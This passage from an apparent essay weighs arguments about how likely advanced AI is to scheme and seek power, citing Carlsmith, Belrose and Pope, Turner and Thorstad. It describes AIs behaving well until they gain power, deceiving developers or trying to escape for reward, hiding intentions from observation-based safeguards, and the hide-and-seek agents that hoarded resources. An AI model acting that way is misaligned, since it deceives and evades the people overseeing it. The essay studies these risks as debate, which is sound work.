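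Belrose and Pope argue very briefly that the inductive bias of neural networks works against long chains of reasoning and sudden changes in behaviour, but neither point is strong enough to support such a low estimate. Models that write out their reasoning can follow long chains, and changing one word of an instruction can completely change a language model's answer, so networks can learn to change their behaviour abruptly. In Belrose and Pope's favour, training directly rewards that kind of change, while there is no reason for it to reward a sudden attempt to seize power.

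They also argue by comparison with the brain. The part of the cortex that handles language learns to predict what people will say without secretly pursuing aims of its own. This is some evidence that learning to predict text needn't produce a schemer. But that part of the cortex doesn't make long-term plans or know that anyone is evaluating it. Whole people do both, and they sometimes behave well only until they have power. Carlsmith's estimate is about systems that, like whole people, make long-term plans and know when they are being evaluated.

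Their most useful proposal is to predict an AI's goals from the behaviour in its training data. If the data rarely shows anyone scheming, a model that imitates it should rarely scheme. They accept that nobody yet knows which patterns in the data will prevail in unfamiliar situations. Experts who read ordinary-looking training sets have also done little better than chance at predicting the side effects of training on them, which makes it hard to be 99.9% sure of the outcome. Their arguments can reasonably lower an estimate of scheming, but they don't come close to justifying cutting the odds by a factor of 333.

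### Dangers that don't depend on counting

Even an AI that never schemed could be dangerous. Carlsmith says scheming is far from his only concern. An AI that cared only about its reward for the current task might still deceive its developers or try to escape to get that reward, especially if the task took a long time. Goal misgeneralisation could also produce an AI that sought power without scheming.

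Training can also reward steps towards power directly. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them, and gave no reward for touching anything. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and to lock up the ramps so the seekers couldn't use them to get over the walls. Carlsmith uses this as a simple example of AIs discovering that resources are useful. Explaining the hiders' behaviour requires knowing what the training rewarded, but not how many goals favour power. The experiment doesn't show how hard such behaviour would be to prevent, since the researchers seem to have designed it to see whether the AIs would learn to use tools.

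Turner, who rejects the counting argument for scheming, still worries about people turning models into agents and giving them very large projects. Power might be useful for such a project, and because the goal is known, this risk doesn't depend on what most other goals favour. He also worries that competition will push companies to hand economic decisions to AI, that governments will misuse AI, and that wealth and power will concentrate in automated systems that nobody understands and among their owners.

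Carlsmith also argues that competition gives people a reason to use systems they don't fully trust. He compares this to a market where flammable tables are the cheapest to make. Customers would rather have fire-resistant tables, but manufacturers still have an incentive to make flammable ones.

Misuse is a different kind of danger, since it could come from an AI that does exactly what its user wants. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that the risk of catastrophe is unacceptably high whether advanced AI is misaligned or aligned. Carlsmith's 5% leaves out cases in which AI gives the wrong people power. A reader who lowered that figure because of the criticism of counting would have no reason to lower their estimate of the risk from misuse.

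### Who has to prove what

Thorstad thinks the arguments are not strong enough to justify their influence on policy. He mentions the summit that the British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023, more than $600 million given to the Future of Life Institute to reduce existential risk from AI, and a California bill called SB 1047. He argues that concern on this scale needs "a correspondingly strong argument". It also takes effort that could go towards poverty, global health, climate change or the immediate harms of AI.

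Turner agrees that some policy proposals rest on unsound arguments, and says governments shouldn't legislate as if scheming were a probable result of ordinary language-model training. But he wants researchers to keep testing for scheming, and he thinks it reasonable to set rules in advance that would trigger decisive action if anyone saw an AI seeking power on its own.

The best reply is that people who deploy powerful AI are making a claim too. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* points out that putting the risk at 5% means being about 95% confident that there will be no such disaster, and that this confidence also needs support. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith's steps treat safety as the default outcome unless a series of things goes wrong, and asks instead how people would reach a situation in which catastrophe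 was extremely unlikely.

A risk estimate can depend heavily on whether it is framed in terms of the steps that lead to disaster or the conditions needed for safety. If disaster requires six steps, each with a 60% probability, the risk is about 5%. If safety requires six things to go right, each with a 95% probability, the risk is about 26%. Both sets of figures might seem cautious to the person choosing them, and neither framing is correct by default.

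The size of the possible loss also supports the reply. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 1.3% risk of it would mean an expected loss of about 100 million lives. Ben Garfinkel, who criticised the classic arguments, puts the existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at only 0.4%. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, he still believes that a risk of this size justifies major efforts to understand and reduce it.

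In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith goes further, saying that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that no developer, including his new employer, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He supports the right kind of global ban on building it until people understand far better how to do so safely. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal, a ban would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and strong public support for it, which puts the burden of proof on developers. Carlsmith had not signed the statement, mainly because he was unsure what kind of public support a safe technology should need.

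The reply has a limit, because if a possible disaster were enough to shift the burden of proof, anyone could block any technology by imagining one. Those who predict danger must therefore give some reason to take it seriously. Counting goals seemed to provide that reason without any knowledge of how developers would build AI. Without the count, they can still point to flawed rewards, agents that learned the wrong goal, and models that broke rules they were given. These examples are enough to justify asking developers for evidence of safety before they release a powerful system. A long worldwide ban would require much greater sacrifices, so Thorstad's demand for a strong argument is harder to dismiss in that case.

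A developer may have to decide whether to pause before either side has proved its case. A comment on Carlsmith's post quotes an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. He said that if an AI might be able to take over the world and might want to, but nobody could tell, his decision would depend on what a pause would achieve. Governments and other companies might be persuaded to act, or they might laugh and carry on.

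Turner's proposal avoids some of this difficulty because it ties the response to something people can observe. It would work well against an AI that seeks power openly while still weak enough to stop, but badly against a schemer, which would hide its intentions until it was too late to respond. Someone who puts the probability of scheming at 0.1% can therefore accept the proposal as a sensible safeguard, while someone who puts it at 25% has good reason to ask for evidence of safety before deployment.
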